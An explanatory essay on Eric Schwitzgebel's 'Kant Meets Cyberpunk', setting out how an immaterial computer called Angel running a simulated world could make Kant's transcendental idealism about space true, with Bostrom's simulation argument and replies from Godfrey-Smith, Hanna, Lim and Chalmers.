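# Schwitzgebel's "Kant Meets Cyberpunk": the simulation hypothesis and transcendental idealism

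## What the paper claims, and the ideas from Kant and Bostrom behind it

The simulation hypothesis holds that we live in a computer simulation. Transcendental idealism, the doctrine of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, holds that space belongs to our way of perceiving things and not to the things as they are apart from us. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel brought the two together in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk* (2019). Cyberpunk is the branch of science fiction that made computer-generated worlds familiar, especially through William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and the film *The Matrix*. Schwitzgebel argues that if we are artificial minds living in such a world, and the computer running it is not itself in space, then space would be only the way things appear to us.

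Schwitzgebel argues that transcendental idealism might be true, and says outright that he is not arguing that it is true or even likely. He uses the usual kind of simulation story, in which the computer stands in a room somewhere, as a "stepping stone". The inhabitants of such a simulation would be badly wrong about their situation, but a materialist could accept the whole story, because a piece of matter in space would still underlie their world. To get from there to transcendental idealism, Schwitzgebel needs a computer with no size or location at the base level, the reality that contains the computer. His example is an immaterial mind named Angel, which computes by thinking. He doubts that we live inside anything much like Angel, but he uses the example to give definite content to a doctrine that he admits can sound "vague and mystical".

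In 1992, as a first-year graduate student, Schwitzgebel read *Neuromancer* and Kant at the same time and thought them closely connected, though older students in his Kant class disagreed. He returned to the idea in a blog post of January 2012, which asks the reader to imagine being born into a cyberspace of straight lines, right angles and primary colours. Someone raised there might take these for necessary features of all objects. The final manuscript of the paper dates from October 2017, and it appeared in *Disputatio*, in a volume dated 2019 that the publisher put online in June 2020. According to David Chalmers's page *Symposia on Reality+*, it was part of a symposium on his article "The Virtual and the Real". Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, is the best-known defender of the view that simulated worlds are real. A revised version of Schwitzgebel's paper became chapter 5 of his book *The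 Weirdness of the World* (2024), in which he hopes for a "modest revival" of transcendental idealism as a minority position.

### The two theses

Schwitzgebel uses "transcendental idealism" to mean the combination of two theses. The first is that spatial properties depend on our minds, so things in themselves, meaning things as they are independently of how any mind perceives them, have no shape, size or position. Minds built differently from ours, but no less intelligent, might not experience objects in space at all. The second thesis is that we cannot know the fundamental nature of things in themselves. Science cannot reveal it, because science starts from observations in which objects already appear in space, and pure reasoning cannot reveal it either.

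One could accept either thesis without the other. One could hold that space depends on us and still hope to learn what lies beneath it, or hold that space is perfectly real but that we will never learn what it ultimately contains. Schwitzgebel wants both, and he sets them together against materialism. Since philosophers have never agreed on what materialism is, he relies on a single commitment, that the physical sciences can discover the fundamental nature of things. He concedes in a note that this is not quite right, because some materialists are pessimistic about how much physics will ever discover. Angel is supposed to make this difficulty harmless, because no materialist, however pessimistic, can accept an immaterial mind at the bottom of everything.

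Despite its name, transcendental idealism allows that what lies beneath appearances may be neither matter nor mind. In the book, Schwitzgebel distinguishes it from metaphysical idealism, which implies that everything is mental.

### Kant on space, and Kant*

Kant set out his view of space in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). The relevant passage runs from A26/B42 to A29/B45, where A and B refer to the first and second editions. He distinguishes inner sense, our awareness of our own states, from outer sense, by which we perceive things as outside us. He writes that space is "nothing but the form of all appearances of outer sense". A form here is the order sensations must have to present us with objects.

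Kant has several reasons for this. To locate something in a different region of space from myself, I must already have a representation of space, so I cannot have learned that representation from experience of such things. Kant also thinks that geometry contains necessary truths, such as that space has only three dimensions, and that neither observation nor the analysis of concepts could supply them. He argues that we can know these truths ahead of experience only because space comes from us, since nobody could perceive a property of things in themselves before those things existed.

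Kant holds that everything that can appear to us as an outer object really is in space, which he calls the "empirical reality" of space. He therefore does not consider space an illusion. He also holds that space is nothing apart from possible experience, which he calls its "transcendental ideality." He does not claim that every mind must perceive spatially, and he says we cannot judge how other thinking beings perceive.

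Schwitzgebel adopts Kant's conclusion but not his argument from geometry, so rejecting Kant's account of geometry is not in itself a reason to reject the paper.

Scholars have long disputed what the conclusion means, and there is probably no major question in Kant interpretation on which they agree less, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*. On "two-world" readings, appearances and things in themselves are different objects. Kant's first reviewers, Christian Garve and J.G.H. Feder, went further in 1782 and took him to be turning bodies into collections of ideas, as George Berkeley had done earlier in the century. Kant was furious, but he does call outer objects "mere representations of our sensibility". On the phenomenalist reading, objects in space exist because we experience them. But this table is presumably one of the causes of my seeing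 it, and it can hardly be a cause if it exists only because I see it.

Milder readings posit only one set of objects. Henry Allison holds that appearances and things in themselves differ only in how we consider these objects, either as objects for minds that perceive in space or apart from that condition. James Van Cleve replied that leaving space out of consideration does not make a thing non-spatial, just as considering him apart from his shoes does not make him barefoot. Rae Langton instead places the difference in the objects' properties. On her reading, we know how things relate to one another and to us, but not what they are like intrinsically.

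Schwitzgebel does not try to settle any of this. He offers one interpretation that he hopes is defensible, and adds that if the historical Kant did not hold it, perhaps a merely possible philosopher, "Kant*", did. He is sympathetic to Lucy Allais's search for a middle position, though he describes his version as "a bit more two-world" than hers. The simulation example almost requires this. The processes that underlie a simulated treasure chest may be scattered across the machine, or may start only when someone opens the lid, so it would be odd to call them the chest itself under another description. The computer must also be a certain way regardless of anyone's standpoint on it, and Allison's reading does not obviously allow that.

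The asterisk also marks departures from Kant. Kant held that time is ideal as well as space, but Schwitzgebel's computer passes from one state to the next, so he has to treat time as real. Kant also thought that we could never perceive things in themselves, whereas the inhabitants of a simulation might just happen to be unable to perceive the base level. Schwitzgebel notices this second difference and sets it aside.

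### The sweetness analogy

Schwitzgebel explains the thesis about space by comparing space with sweetness. Ice cream is sweet, black coffee is not, and milk tastes sweet to some people but not to others. On one plausible view, being sweet just means tending to produce certain experiences in us. Aliens who had no sense of taste and denied that anything was sweet would be missing a fact about human beings, not about ice cream considered apart from them. Yet ice cream really is sweet. Schwitzgebel wants to say the same of space: objects do have spatial properties, but having them consists in dependably producing spatial experiences in minds like ours.

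The analogy between sweetness and space depends on a contestable account of taste. Schwitzgebel declines to identify sweetness with the proportion of sugar molecules because the two match only roughly. Anyone who thinks sweetness is some more complicated chemical property will see nothing in the example that applies to space.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant warned against comparing space to colours and tastes, which he called "altogether insufficient" as examples. When we say that a rose's colour looks different to different people, we contrast these looks with the rose as if it were a thing in itself. But the rose is an object in space, so for Kant it is already an appearance, and the example doesn't show how appearances differ from things in themselves. Also, an outer object can reach our senses without having a taste, but not without being somewhere in space.

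Two years later, in the *Prolegomena*, Kant used much the same comparison. Philosophers had long denied that warmth, colour and taste belong to things in themselves, and nobody accused them of denying that the things exist. Kant added extension, place and shape to the list and asked for the same treatment. The two passages conflict less than they seem to, because Kant has different aims in them. The comparison with colour works well enough in the *Prolegomena*, where he is answering the charge that his philosophy does away with bodies, but it misleads in the *Critique*, where he is explaining what kind of dependence on the mind he means.

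In *Kant's idealism and the secondary quality analogy*, Allais bases a whole interpretation of Kant on the *Prolegomena* passage. She argues that earlier commentators dismissed the passage because they read it through Locke's or Berkeley's theory of colour. Her view is close to what Schwitzgebel needs. As *Allais on Transcendental Idealism* (2011) summarises it, the properties that appear to us depend on minds, but the objects that have them do not.

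He adds two caveats to the comparison between sweetness and space. A photon is neither sweet nor unsweet, since nobody could taste one, whereas (if Kant is right) we perceive everything outside us as spatial. Sweetness is also too specific, because it corresponds to something like being square. The proper counterpart of being in space at all would be having some position in the range of possible tastes, such as 5 for sweetness, 2 for sourness, 3 for saltiness and zero for bitterness and umami.

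The last difference is harder to work around. We can learn what underlies sweetness by studying molecules and brains, but we can't learn what underlies space in the same way, since on Kant's view every object that science studies is an object in space. So the analogy shows how space might depend on us but doesn't support the thesis about knowledge. A simulation is a better analogy for that thesis, because its inhabitants could investigate their world with great care and never learn what kind of machine was running it.

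### Bostrom's simulation argument

Schwitzgebel's argument needs sims, conscious subjects whose minds and surroundings both run on a computer. He takes the idea from Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). The people in *The Matrix* don't suit his argument because they have biological bodies, which lie in a warehouse while a computer feeds them experiences, so their brains are still located in space.

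Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He then estimates how much computation an "ancestor-simulation", a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, would need. He allows for 100 billion people living 50 years each, at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, which comes to roughly 10^34 to 10^37 operations. (Bostrom prints 10^33 to 10^36, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could complete even the higher number in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. A "posthuman" civilisation, one with most of the technology that physical law permits, could run enormous numbers of these simulations.

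From this Bostrom infers that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting heads. Let *p* be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, *N* the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and *H* the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it gets that far. For every *H* people in original histories there are then, on average, *pNH* people in simulated ones. The fraction *f* of all such people who are simulated is *pNH* / (*pNH* + *H*), and since *H* cancels,

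*f* = *pN* / (*pN* + 1).

Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand survives (*p* = 0.001) and that the survivors run an average of a million simulations each (*N* = 1,000,000). Then *pN* is 1,000 and *f* is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. So *f* can be close to 1 even when few civilisations survive, if *N* is large enough.

A lack of interest in running ancestor-simulations could also make *f* small. Bostrom breaks *N* into the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run them and the average number that those interested civilisations run. If one in a billion wanted to, and each of those ran a billion simulations, *N* would be 1, and *f* would fall to about 0.001 at the same survival rate.

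To get from *f* to a belief about oneself, Bostrom adds a premise that he calls a "bland" principle of indifference. If a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and I have no evidence about whether I am one of them, then my credence (degree of belief) that I am simulated should be *x*. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no detectable effects. If 30 per cent of people carry it and I have not been tested, I should think it 30 per cent likely that I carry it.

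Bostrom concludes only that at least one of the alternatives holds, and he recommends dividing one's credence among them "roughly evenly". People often misremember the argument as a proof that we are probably simulated, but someone can accept all his reasoning and still deny that we are sims. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a later article in the journal *Analysis*, does this by defending the second alternative. It argues that a civilisation that cannot rule out being simulated has a selfish reason not to create conscious sims, because simulations inside simulations might overload the base-level computer or lead whoever controls it to switch everything off.

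Schwitzgebel can use Bostrom's idea of simulated minds but not his probability calculation, because every computer in Bostrom's paper is physical. Bostrom speaks of minds running on "physical substrates", bases his estimates on engineering, and says that if we are simulated, the cosmos we observe is a tiny piece of "the totality of physical existence". His formula covers only simulations run on machines in space, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that we are simulated on a machine outside space. Bostrom allows that the physics of the base level may differ from ours. Schwitzgebel extends this to a base level without space, so he has to explain how anything there could compute.

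## How a computer outside space could run a world that appears spatial

### The warehouse and the treasure chest

The people in *The Matrix* can dance at a party without leaving the warehouse where their bodies lie. The dance floor is what Schwitzgebel calls an empirical object, something a person experiences as laid out in the space around them. The warehouse isn't an empirical object for the dancers, because they can't get to it. Each dancer has two bodies, an empirical one that moves to the music and a biological one that lies still.

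Suppose someone tells a dancer about the warehouse, and the dancer asks which way it is. No answer would be right, because the warehouse is not north or south of the dance floor, or above or below it, and the dancer could not walk towards it. In Schwitzgebel's terms, the two places belong to different spatial manifolds. A spatial manifold is a space whose parts are all spatially related to one another. The film shows that something can sustain a spatial world without being anywhere in that world's space, though it doesn't yet give us anything outside space altogether.

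A manifold can also contain things that nobody is perceiving. For example, two players in a virtual-reality game might disagree about whether a dragon or a treasure chest is behind a closed door. If they would see a chest on opening the door, the player who said there was a chest is right. Schwitzgebel suggests, following Berkeley and John Stuart Mill, that the unseen chest may be there simply because they would see it if they opened the door. No single item in the computer has to correspond to it. In a note to the book, Schwitzgebel adds that a simulation could save computation by leaving most details blank until they mattered to someone, or even by filling them in afterwards and editing that person's memory to match.

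### Sims and the base level

Schwitzgebel describes several ways that sims, who unlike the dancers have no biological brains, could come to exist. A conscious robot might connect its computer brain to a virtual world. Programmers might redesign the game *The Sims* so that its characters had experiences. Or people might scan their brains and live on as software, as in Greg Egan's science-fiction novels. These scenarios all assume that a computer could be conscious. Schwitzgebel grants this in the paper for the sake of argument, and in the book he recommends a credence between 5 and 95 per cent.

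At the base level there might be only "a gray hunk of computer in a small, dark room", while the sims experience a huge and colourful world. The simulated world depends on the base level. Smashing the computer would end the simulated world, whereas nothing the sims do would normally destroy the base level. Schwitzgebel also takes the base level to be more fundamental. He offers several ways to express this and doesn't choose among them, since any would serve. One is that the treasure chest is nothing but computation, but not the other way around. In Kant's vocabulary, the chest is a phenomenon, a thing as it appears, and whatever underlies it is a noumenon.

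So far, the noumenon is a computer that exists in space. Schwitzgebel has to show that something outside space could run the simulation.

### Angel as a computer

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple imaginary machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states, including one in which it starts and at least one in which it stops. The machine follows a finite list of rules. Each rule applies to a particular state and symbol under the head, and specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter and which direction to move by one square. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later remarked that nothing in the idea of computation requires matter.

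Schwitzgebel takes Putnam's remark literally. Angel is a soul of the kind René Descartes believed in, which thinks, feels, exists in time and has causal powers. It also has a perfect memory. Its moods serve as the states, from extreme sadness at the start to extreme happiness at the end. Its symbols are musical pitches that it imagines, with middle C as the blank. Instead of a tape, Angel remembers a pitch for each whole number, and instead of moving a head along the tape, it keeps a running total and adds or subtracts 1. To write a symbol, it memorises a new pitch for the current number. (The tape that Schwitzgebel prints as an example begins with the opening notes of Beethoven's "Für Elise".)

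Schwitzgebel describes the form of Angel's rules but doesn't give a complete program. The following small one is an added illustration. Angel remembers E5 for 0, D#5 for 1 and E5 for 2, and middle C for every number after that. It has three rules, all for when it is extremely sad:

- On recalling E5, memorise D#5 in its place, stay sad and add 1.
- On recalling D#5, memorise E5 in its place, stay sad and add 1.
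- On recalling middle C, leave it as it is, add 1, become perfectly happy and halt.

| Step | Running total | Pitch recalled | Pitch memorised | Mood afterwards | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | E5 | D#5 | extremely sad | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | D#5 | E5 | extremely sad | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | E5 | D#5 | extremely sad | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | middle C | middle C | perfectly happy; halts | 4 |

After four steps Angel remembers D#5, E5, D#5. If E5 stands for 1 and D#5 for 0, Angel has turned 101 into 010, which is a small but real computation. A more complex program would need more moods and rules, but the rules would be of the same kind.

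Nothing in these four steps has a size or a position in space. A Turing machine uses a paper tape to keep its symbols in order, and the whole numbers can do that equally well. Schwitzgebel concedes in a note to the book that, on some theories of space, this kind of structure might make Angel spatial after all. Chalmers (2019), in *The Virtual as the Digital*, defended a theory on which something counts as space because of the role it plays.

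Other difficulties are easier to resolve. Descartes thought that moods and imagination arise from the soul's union with a body, so Schwitzgebel offers to replace them with purely mathematical thoughts. If Angel is free to stop following the rules, a full description of the computation might also have to include that possibility.

Schwitzgebel lets readers who think the idea of a soul is incoherent substitute any entity that materialism forbids and that has enough structure to compute. These conditions are too weak, because a ghost that filled a room might meet both yet be in space. The substitute would still count against materialism, but it supports the thesis about space only if it also has no spatial properties.

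### Kate and Peer

Schwitzgebel gets from Angel's arithmetic to a world with people in it by relying on the common view that what a computer is made of doesn't matter as long as it carries out the right operations. He borrows two conscious sims, Kate and Peer, from Egan's novel *Permutation City*. They lie in a meadow and watch the clouds for what seems to them about ten minutes. A computer of the 22nd century might produce those ten minutes in a fraction of a second, and one from the early 21st century might need months. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, would need a maintenance crew working for generations. In principle, a head that moves along a paper tape writing 1s and 0s could also do it.

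If a paper tape could run Kate and Peer, it is hard to see why Angel couldn't. Kate's and Peer's minds would then be distinct from Angel's, and Angel wouldn't have to know about them, because it could follow its rules without knowing what the program was for. In his "Chinese room" argument, John Searle imagines a similar situation, in which a man follows rules for Chinese symbols he doesn't understand. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

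Schwitzgebel admits that the paper tape is bizarre enough to make one wonder about the assumptions behind it. He notes that one could resist by holding that consciousness needs many processes running at once, or processes that run fast enough. He considers these positions coherent but thinks people who already accept conscious sims rarely hold them. He doesn't treat the strangeness as decisive, since he believes every general theory of consciousness has some very strange consequences.

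### From Angel to transcendental idealism

Suppose we are in the position of Kate and Peer. Our experience would depend on an immaterial soul running a program that includes us. We might be unable to discover the soul's nature through science or pure reasoning. Space would be the way our minds keep track of our dealings with each other and with the rest of the program, roughly as taste helps us deal with food. Both theses of transcendental idealism would then be true, and materialism would be false.

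Schwitzgebel argues that we have no decisive evidence against this scenario. Physicists in a simulated world could collect excellent evidence that everything was material, but they would learn nothing about Angel from it. One could still reject the scenario in the manner of G. E. Moore, who treated ordinary beliefs as more certain than any argument against them. Schwitzgebel notes that this response just assumes from the start that the scenario is false.

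Schwitzgebel uses "might" to mean that we can't rule the scenario out, which is weaker than showing that it is possible. If souls are impossible, or if computation can never produce consciousness, then the Angel story is impossible too, however easy it seems to imagine. To defeat the argument, a critic must therefore show that we know something incompatible with the story, not just that the story is improbable.

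### The objection from biological consciousness

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, doubts that experiences like ours could exist in a computer. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains. Neurons send one another discrete electrical pulses, but the brain also has large-scale oscillations, in which ions move rhythmically across cell membranes. The oscillations make neurons more or less ready to fire, and the firing in turn changes the oscillations. A neuron that fires at a slightly different moment may join the activity of a different group of neurons. If experience depends on details like these, a system made of something else would differ from a brain in ways that matter for experience.

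Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes between representing a process and having it. A program can store a number for the voltage at each point in a brain and keep updating the numbers, but he thinks that writing values to many memory addresses very quickly doesn't give the computer the brain's oscillations. He was thinking of ordinary computers, but the description fits Angel almost exactly, because Angel's tape consists only of numbered memories.

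Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a simulated brain doesn't have to copy a real one perfectly. Brains are noisy, so humanlike behaviour can't depend on infinitely exact timing, and a simulation needs only as much precision as the noise permits. He also denies that a computer merely represents the oscillations, because its parts really affect one another, in a pattern that at some level of abstraction can be the same as the pattern among neurons. He thinks this pattern is what matters for consciousness, though he accepts that the biological view is a serious possibility.

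Chalmers's reply carries over to Angel only if Angel's thoughts affect one another as the parts of a computer do. Schwitzgebel supposes that they do, since recalling a certain pitch changes Angel's mood. But Angel changes one memory at a time, so anything resembling a brain-wide oscillation would be spread over an enormous number of separate steps. Someone could accept Chalmers's reply for ordinary computers and still be unsure whether it applies to Angel.

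Schwitzgebel doesn't need to settle the dispute. In *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), a rejoinder to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith puts the probability that roughly humanlike sims could be conscious at 10 per cent. He thinks it far less likely that anyone would create billions of them, but that matters to Bostrom's argument and not to Schwitzgebel's, which needs only one simulated world. He would no doubt give Angel less than 10 per cent. But Schwitzgebel is arguing only for a possibility, so to block the argument Godfrey-Smith would need grounds for saying that such sims are impossible, and he doesn't say that they are.

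Schwitzgebel also gives a weaker reply. He argues that even excellent evidence that only creatures with biological brains are conscious would not settle the matter, because sims could have the same evidence about the brains in their world. This is true if there could be sims, but Godfrey-Smith doubts that there could be. If he is right, there would be no sims for such evidence to mislead.

### Kantian refutations of simulation scenarios

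Some philosophers have used Kantian methods to argue that we cannot be in a simulation. If their arguments worked, they would threaten Schwitzgebel's position more seriously. Robert Hanna presents one in *The Refutation of Digital Idealism* (2024), an essay on the website Against Professional Philosophy. He models it on Kant's "Refutation of Idealism", which tries to show that I can be aware of my existence in time only if there are objects in space outside me.

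Hanna starts from a fact his readers can't coherently deny, that they are reading his sentence. To read it, they must scan it in some direction and tell it from its mirror image, which he prints for comparison. He argues that only a living animal in a three-dimensional space with a left and a right could do this. A being in a simulation with nothing outside it would be living in a "digitally-encoded, 2-dimensional representation" and so could not read the sentence. He concludes that his readers are not such beings.

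Hanna's argument doesn't apply to Angel, because its target is the claim that we may be in a simulation and that "nothing exists outside it", and Angel exists outside the simulation. The site repeated that target word for word in *Kant, Manifest Realism, Weak Transcendental Idealism, and The Refutation of Digital Idealism* (2026). The argument would also be hard to extend, because Hanna gives no reason in the essay why a simulated world should have only two dimensions. Kate and Peer have left and right hands, and they could tell a page from its reflection.

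In *Simulations, Skepticisms, and Transcendental Arguments* (2024), Abraham Lim of the University of Cologne considers simulations that do have something outside them. In what he calls the Hard simulation, a civilisation has always simulated us and never communicates with us. Lim imagines a sim called Simon who wonders whether he is in one. If he is, Lim argues, Simon has never come across a brain or anyone who has studied one. His word "brain" could refer to brains only because the simulators had arranged it, and his understanding of the word would owe nothing to his own use of reason. But Simon is using that word to think about his situation, so he would have to say that he is not using reason in the thought he is now having, which is incoherent. Lim concludes that a sim must reject the idea of being simulated. Since we can understand the idea, he says, we are not sims.

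Lim defines the Hard simulation as relying on advanced technology and an unknown physical law, so Angel again falls outside the definition. This matters less here, because the same reasoning works with Angel in place of the civilisation. The problem is the claim that Simon has never come across a brain. His world contains brains as empirical objects, and he could have learned the word in a biology class by looking at one and thinking about what the teacher said. His word would then refer to the brains in his world, and he would have used his reason to learn it.

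Simon has never encountered the base level, so one might still doubt whether his words could describe anything there. This is a serious problem for a hypothesis about brains in vats, but much less of one for Angel, because Schwitzgebel describes Angel in terms of thoughts, moods, numbers and remembered sounds, all of which a sim would know from its own experience.

Lim also argues against the idea that we might be wrong about every aspect of the external world. Anyone in that position who concluded that their world contained no undeluded people would be right about that. This argument doesn't affect the Angel scenario either, since Schwitzgebel allows that its inhabitants can be right about chests, meadows and clouds.

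Lim also discusses Bostrom's suggestion that simulators could make a window pop up in front of us, announcing that we live in a simulation. Lim thinks we can't coherently imagine receiving such news. If Bostrom is right, however, his suggestion is a problem for the thesis about knowledge, because Angel could tell its sims what they were, and its nature would be unknown to them only until it did. Schwitzgebel claims only that Angel's fundamental structure "might be unknowable to us", and his example supports nothing stronger.

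### Time, causation and the distance from Kant

In his 2012 blog post, Schwitzgebel noted that the matrix in *Neuromancer* has time, causation and three dimensions, like the world outside it. With Angel he removes the three dimensions but keeps time and causation, since recalling a pitch makes Angel change its mood. Kant held that neither time nor causation belongs to things in themselves. In a 2019 blog post, *Why I Write Weird Stuff, Like "Kant Meets Cyberpunk"*, Schwitzgebel wrote that the scenario isn't full-blown Kant but "knocks on Kant's door". Some writers think that computation can exist abstractly, without changing over time, which would bring Angel closer to Kant. Schwitzgebel doesn't rely on this idea, and says in the book that he finds it hard to assess.

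Angel is also a mind, and Kant would not have allowed us to describe things in themselves as minds. Chalmers suggested that the view might be closer to Friedrich Schelling's, a German idealist of the generation after Kant. Schwitzgebel agrees that it might be if he were claiming that reality is fundamentally mental. But he claims only that reality might be non-material, and he chose a soul as the most familiar example of something non-material.

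In the book he extends the argument to time and causation. Physicists since Einstein have treated space and time as closely connected, so it may be hard to hold that space depends on our minds but time does not. If time does depend on our minds, and an effect can't come before its cause, then causation may depend on them too. A Cartesian soul, which exists in time and causes things, would then be only an appearance.

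The argument from physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists study the time of our own world, which need not be Angel's time. Kate and Peer's ten minutes might take generations at the base level. Space and time could be as closely connected in the simulation as relativity requires, while Angel had one thought after another. So the example is compatible with the idea that time as we measure it belongs to the simulated level, but not with Kant's stronger claim that things in themselves have no temporal order.

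Schwitzgebel accepts that a more thorough idealism might be more plausible than the Angel scenario, but he doubts that anyone can imagine in detail a reality without space, time or causation. He calls Angel "paint-ball Kant for a prepaid hour". The scenario satisfies his definition of transcendental idealism, which mentions only space and what we can know. But he can't make it an example of Kant's full doctrine by removing time too, because without a sequence of states Angel wouldn't be computing anything in the ordinary sense.

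## Whether such a computer would have spatial properties after all

Angel is supposed to have no size or location, but to run Kate and Peer's meadow it would have to keep track of where everything in the meadow is. Chalmers holds that whatever plays the role of space is space. If he is right, Angel may have spatial properties after all, and Schwitzgebel's example would not show how things in themselves could lack them.

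### Simulation realism

Chalmers's account of space supports his view that a simulated world is a real one. He first defended that view in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), an essay for the website of the film *The Matrix*. He argued that people who had spent their whole lives in a simulation would be right to believe in tables. If they discovered the simulation, they would learn something about what tables are made of but have no reason to stop believing in them. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), Chalmers argued that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictions. *The Simulation Hypothesis* notes that one of the main theses of his book *Reality+* (2022) is that the objects around us are real even if we are in a simulation. Another is that we can't know we are not in one.

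On this view, living in a simulation roughly means that someone created our world and that computation underlies its physics. Neither claim implies that there are no tables, any more than the discovery of atoms did. Chalmers even says that the machines in *The Matrix* are making a philosophical mistake if they think they are deceiving people about tables. The people's beliefs are mainly about the world they live in, so they may know nothing of the laws outside it without having false beliefs about those laws.

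Schwitzgebel has some sympathy with this view, and he treats the treasure chest behind the door similarly. But he thinks the chest is really in space because it would dependably give us spatial experiences, while Chalmers thinks its being in space doesn't depend on us in that way.

### Space as whatever plays the role of space

In *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World*, Chalmers begins with colour. An apple looks as if a simple quality, redness, were spread over its surface. Chalmers imagines a Garden of Eden where things have exactly the qualities they seem to have. Physicists found no such qualities in our world, only surfaces that reflect light in complicated ways. Galileo concluded that objects have no colours. The more popular response has been to keep calling apples red and to say that redness is whatever property of their surfaces normally causes our experiences of red.

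Chalmers gives a similar account of space, which seems to us to be a fixed, three-dimensional container. Einstein showed that shape is relative to a frame of reference, so nothing is absolutely square. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the fundamental space has three dimensions for every particle, and in some theories of quantum gravity there is no space at the fundamental level. Chalmers still holds that things can be square, because he adopts spatial functionalism, the view that space is whatever plays the role of space. If we are in the Matrix, squareness is a property of digital structures, and space is "no more illusory than it is in quantum gravity".

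Part of the role of space is physical. Objects move continuously from place to place, and they mostly affect what is near them. Philosophers usually express the second point as "no action at a distance", and Chalmers turns it into a definition: "Distance is what there's no action at." (He credits the idea to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, and would accept "less action" if physics allows some exceptions.) The other part is to cause spatial experience. Square things normally look square, and distant things normally look distant.

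A thought experiment in Chalmers's *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience* gives one reason to accept functionalism. A newborn is fitted with lenses that swap left and right, and with devices that do the same for the other senses and for movement, and wears them for life. Chalmers judges that the child would not be under a lifelong illusion, because its experiences would come to represent whatever normally caused them. If we instead grasped what left is directly, without relying on what causes our experiences, evolution might have swapped left and right in our experience long ago. We would then all be wrong about which side things are on, and we could not easily rule this out.

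### The case for a spatial Angel

Schwitzgebel raises the structuralist objection himself. Suppose that Kate and Peer's meadow has a river with a footbridge. Angel might associate its memories of the near bank with numbers around 12, and those of the far bank with numbers around four million. We can't infer the river's width from those numbers, but we can infer it from the program's rules, which require a ball to pass over the water before it lands on the other side, and make Peer's shout fainter when Kate hears it from across the river. Something in the pattern of Angel's thoughts must therefore correspond to "next to" and "across the river from".

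If distance is whatever limits movement and interaction, this pattern is distance. It would exist even when neither Kate nor Peer was looking at the river. The width of the river would then be a feature of Angel's thoughts, and so of things in themselves, even though Angel as a whole wouldn't be thirty metres wide or lie somewhere in the meadow. That contradicts the first thesis of transcendental idealism.

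One might answer that recording a distance is different from having one. A table of the distances between European cities isn't as wide as Europe. Chalmers can accommodate this, because he identifies space with whatever actually plays the role of space in our normal environment. An observer watching a computer simulate our universe would be right to say that the machine was much smaller than a universe, because the structures inside it would not be what the observer calls space. The simulation's inhabitants use the word for those structures, so Kate could truly say that the river was thirty metres wide even though an engineer could truly say that nothing in the computer was that wide.

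This creates a special difficulty for Schwitzgebel, because he is asking whether we might be in Kate's position. If we are, our word "space" refers to the pattern in Angel's thoughts, and our claim that Angel has no spatial properties is false. We would be speaking as if we were outside the simulation while using a word we learned inside it.

The objection depends on an analysis that Chalmers hasn't completed. He thinks the hardest task is to define our ordinary notion of space without mentioning experience, and then to find something that fits the definition in a world that isn't spatial at its fundamental level. He calls it an open question whether the roles space plays in movement and interaction are enough.

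### Making experience part of what space is

Schwitzgebel's first reply is that the role of space may essentially include our experiences of it. This depends on whether experience is part of what space is or only fixes what the word "space" refers to. People first identified water by its look and taste, but it would still have been water if no animal had ever drunk it, so experience only fixed what the word referred to. Poison is different, because a substance is poisonous only in virtue of what it would do to some living thing.

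Schwitzgebel needs space to be like poison, or like sweetness as he understands it, in that a structure must count as spatial at least partly because it tends to produce spatial experiences in us. He adds that the definition must be "nonrigid", meaning that in any situation we imagine, it applies to whatever produces the experiences in that situation. If we used our experiences only to find a structure that could exist as space without them, we would be treating space like water, and the view would not be idealist.

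In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers treats space like water, saying that experience helps to fix what our spatial words refer to but that the properties themselves don't depend on experience. He favours what he calls combined spatial functionalism, in which physical and experiential roles both help to fix the reference.

Imagining the same computation without any conscious subjects brings out the difference, but it isn't enough to imagine that Kate and Peer have left. If Angel went on running the empty meadow, both philosophers could agree that the river still had a width. It would still tend to produce spatial experiences, as the unseen treasure chest does, even if nobody was there to have them.

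So suppose instead that Angel runs the complete program, including two figures who walk and talk exactly like Kate and Peer, but that no computation of any kind can produce consciousness. The river now has no tendency to give anyone an experience. According to Schwitzgebel's reply, it has no width either. Chalmers considers a similar case, a "zombie" world physically like ours but without consciousness. He says that something there would still play the physical part of the role, and that this would be enough for it to count as space. By the same reasoning, the river in the unconscious meadow would be as wide as before. (Anyone who thinks that the right computation guarantees consciousness will say that Angel couldn't run such a program.)

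Chalmers has another reason not to make experience essential to space. His best-known argument against materialism requires that a zombie world be conceivable. Daniel Stoljar pointed out a tension between this and functionalism about space. If being spatial just meant causing certain experiences, any world with space would have to contain consciousness, so a zombie world with space would be inconceivable. Combined functionalism largely avoids the problem because the physical part of the role can be enough by itself. Chalmers admits that our everyday notion of space has some conceptual link to experience, but says that the notion used in physics does not.

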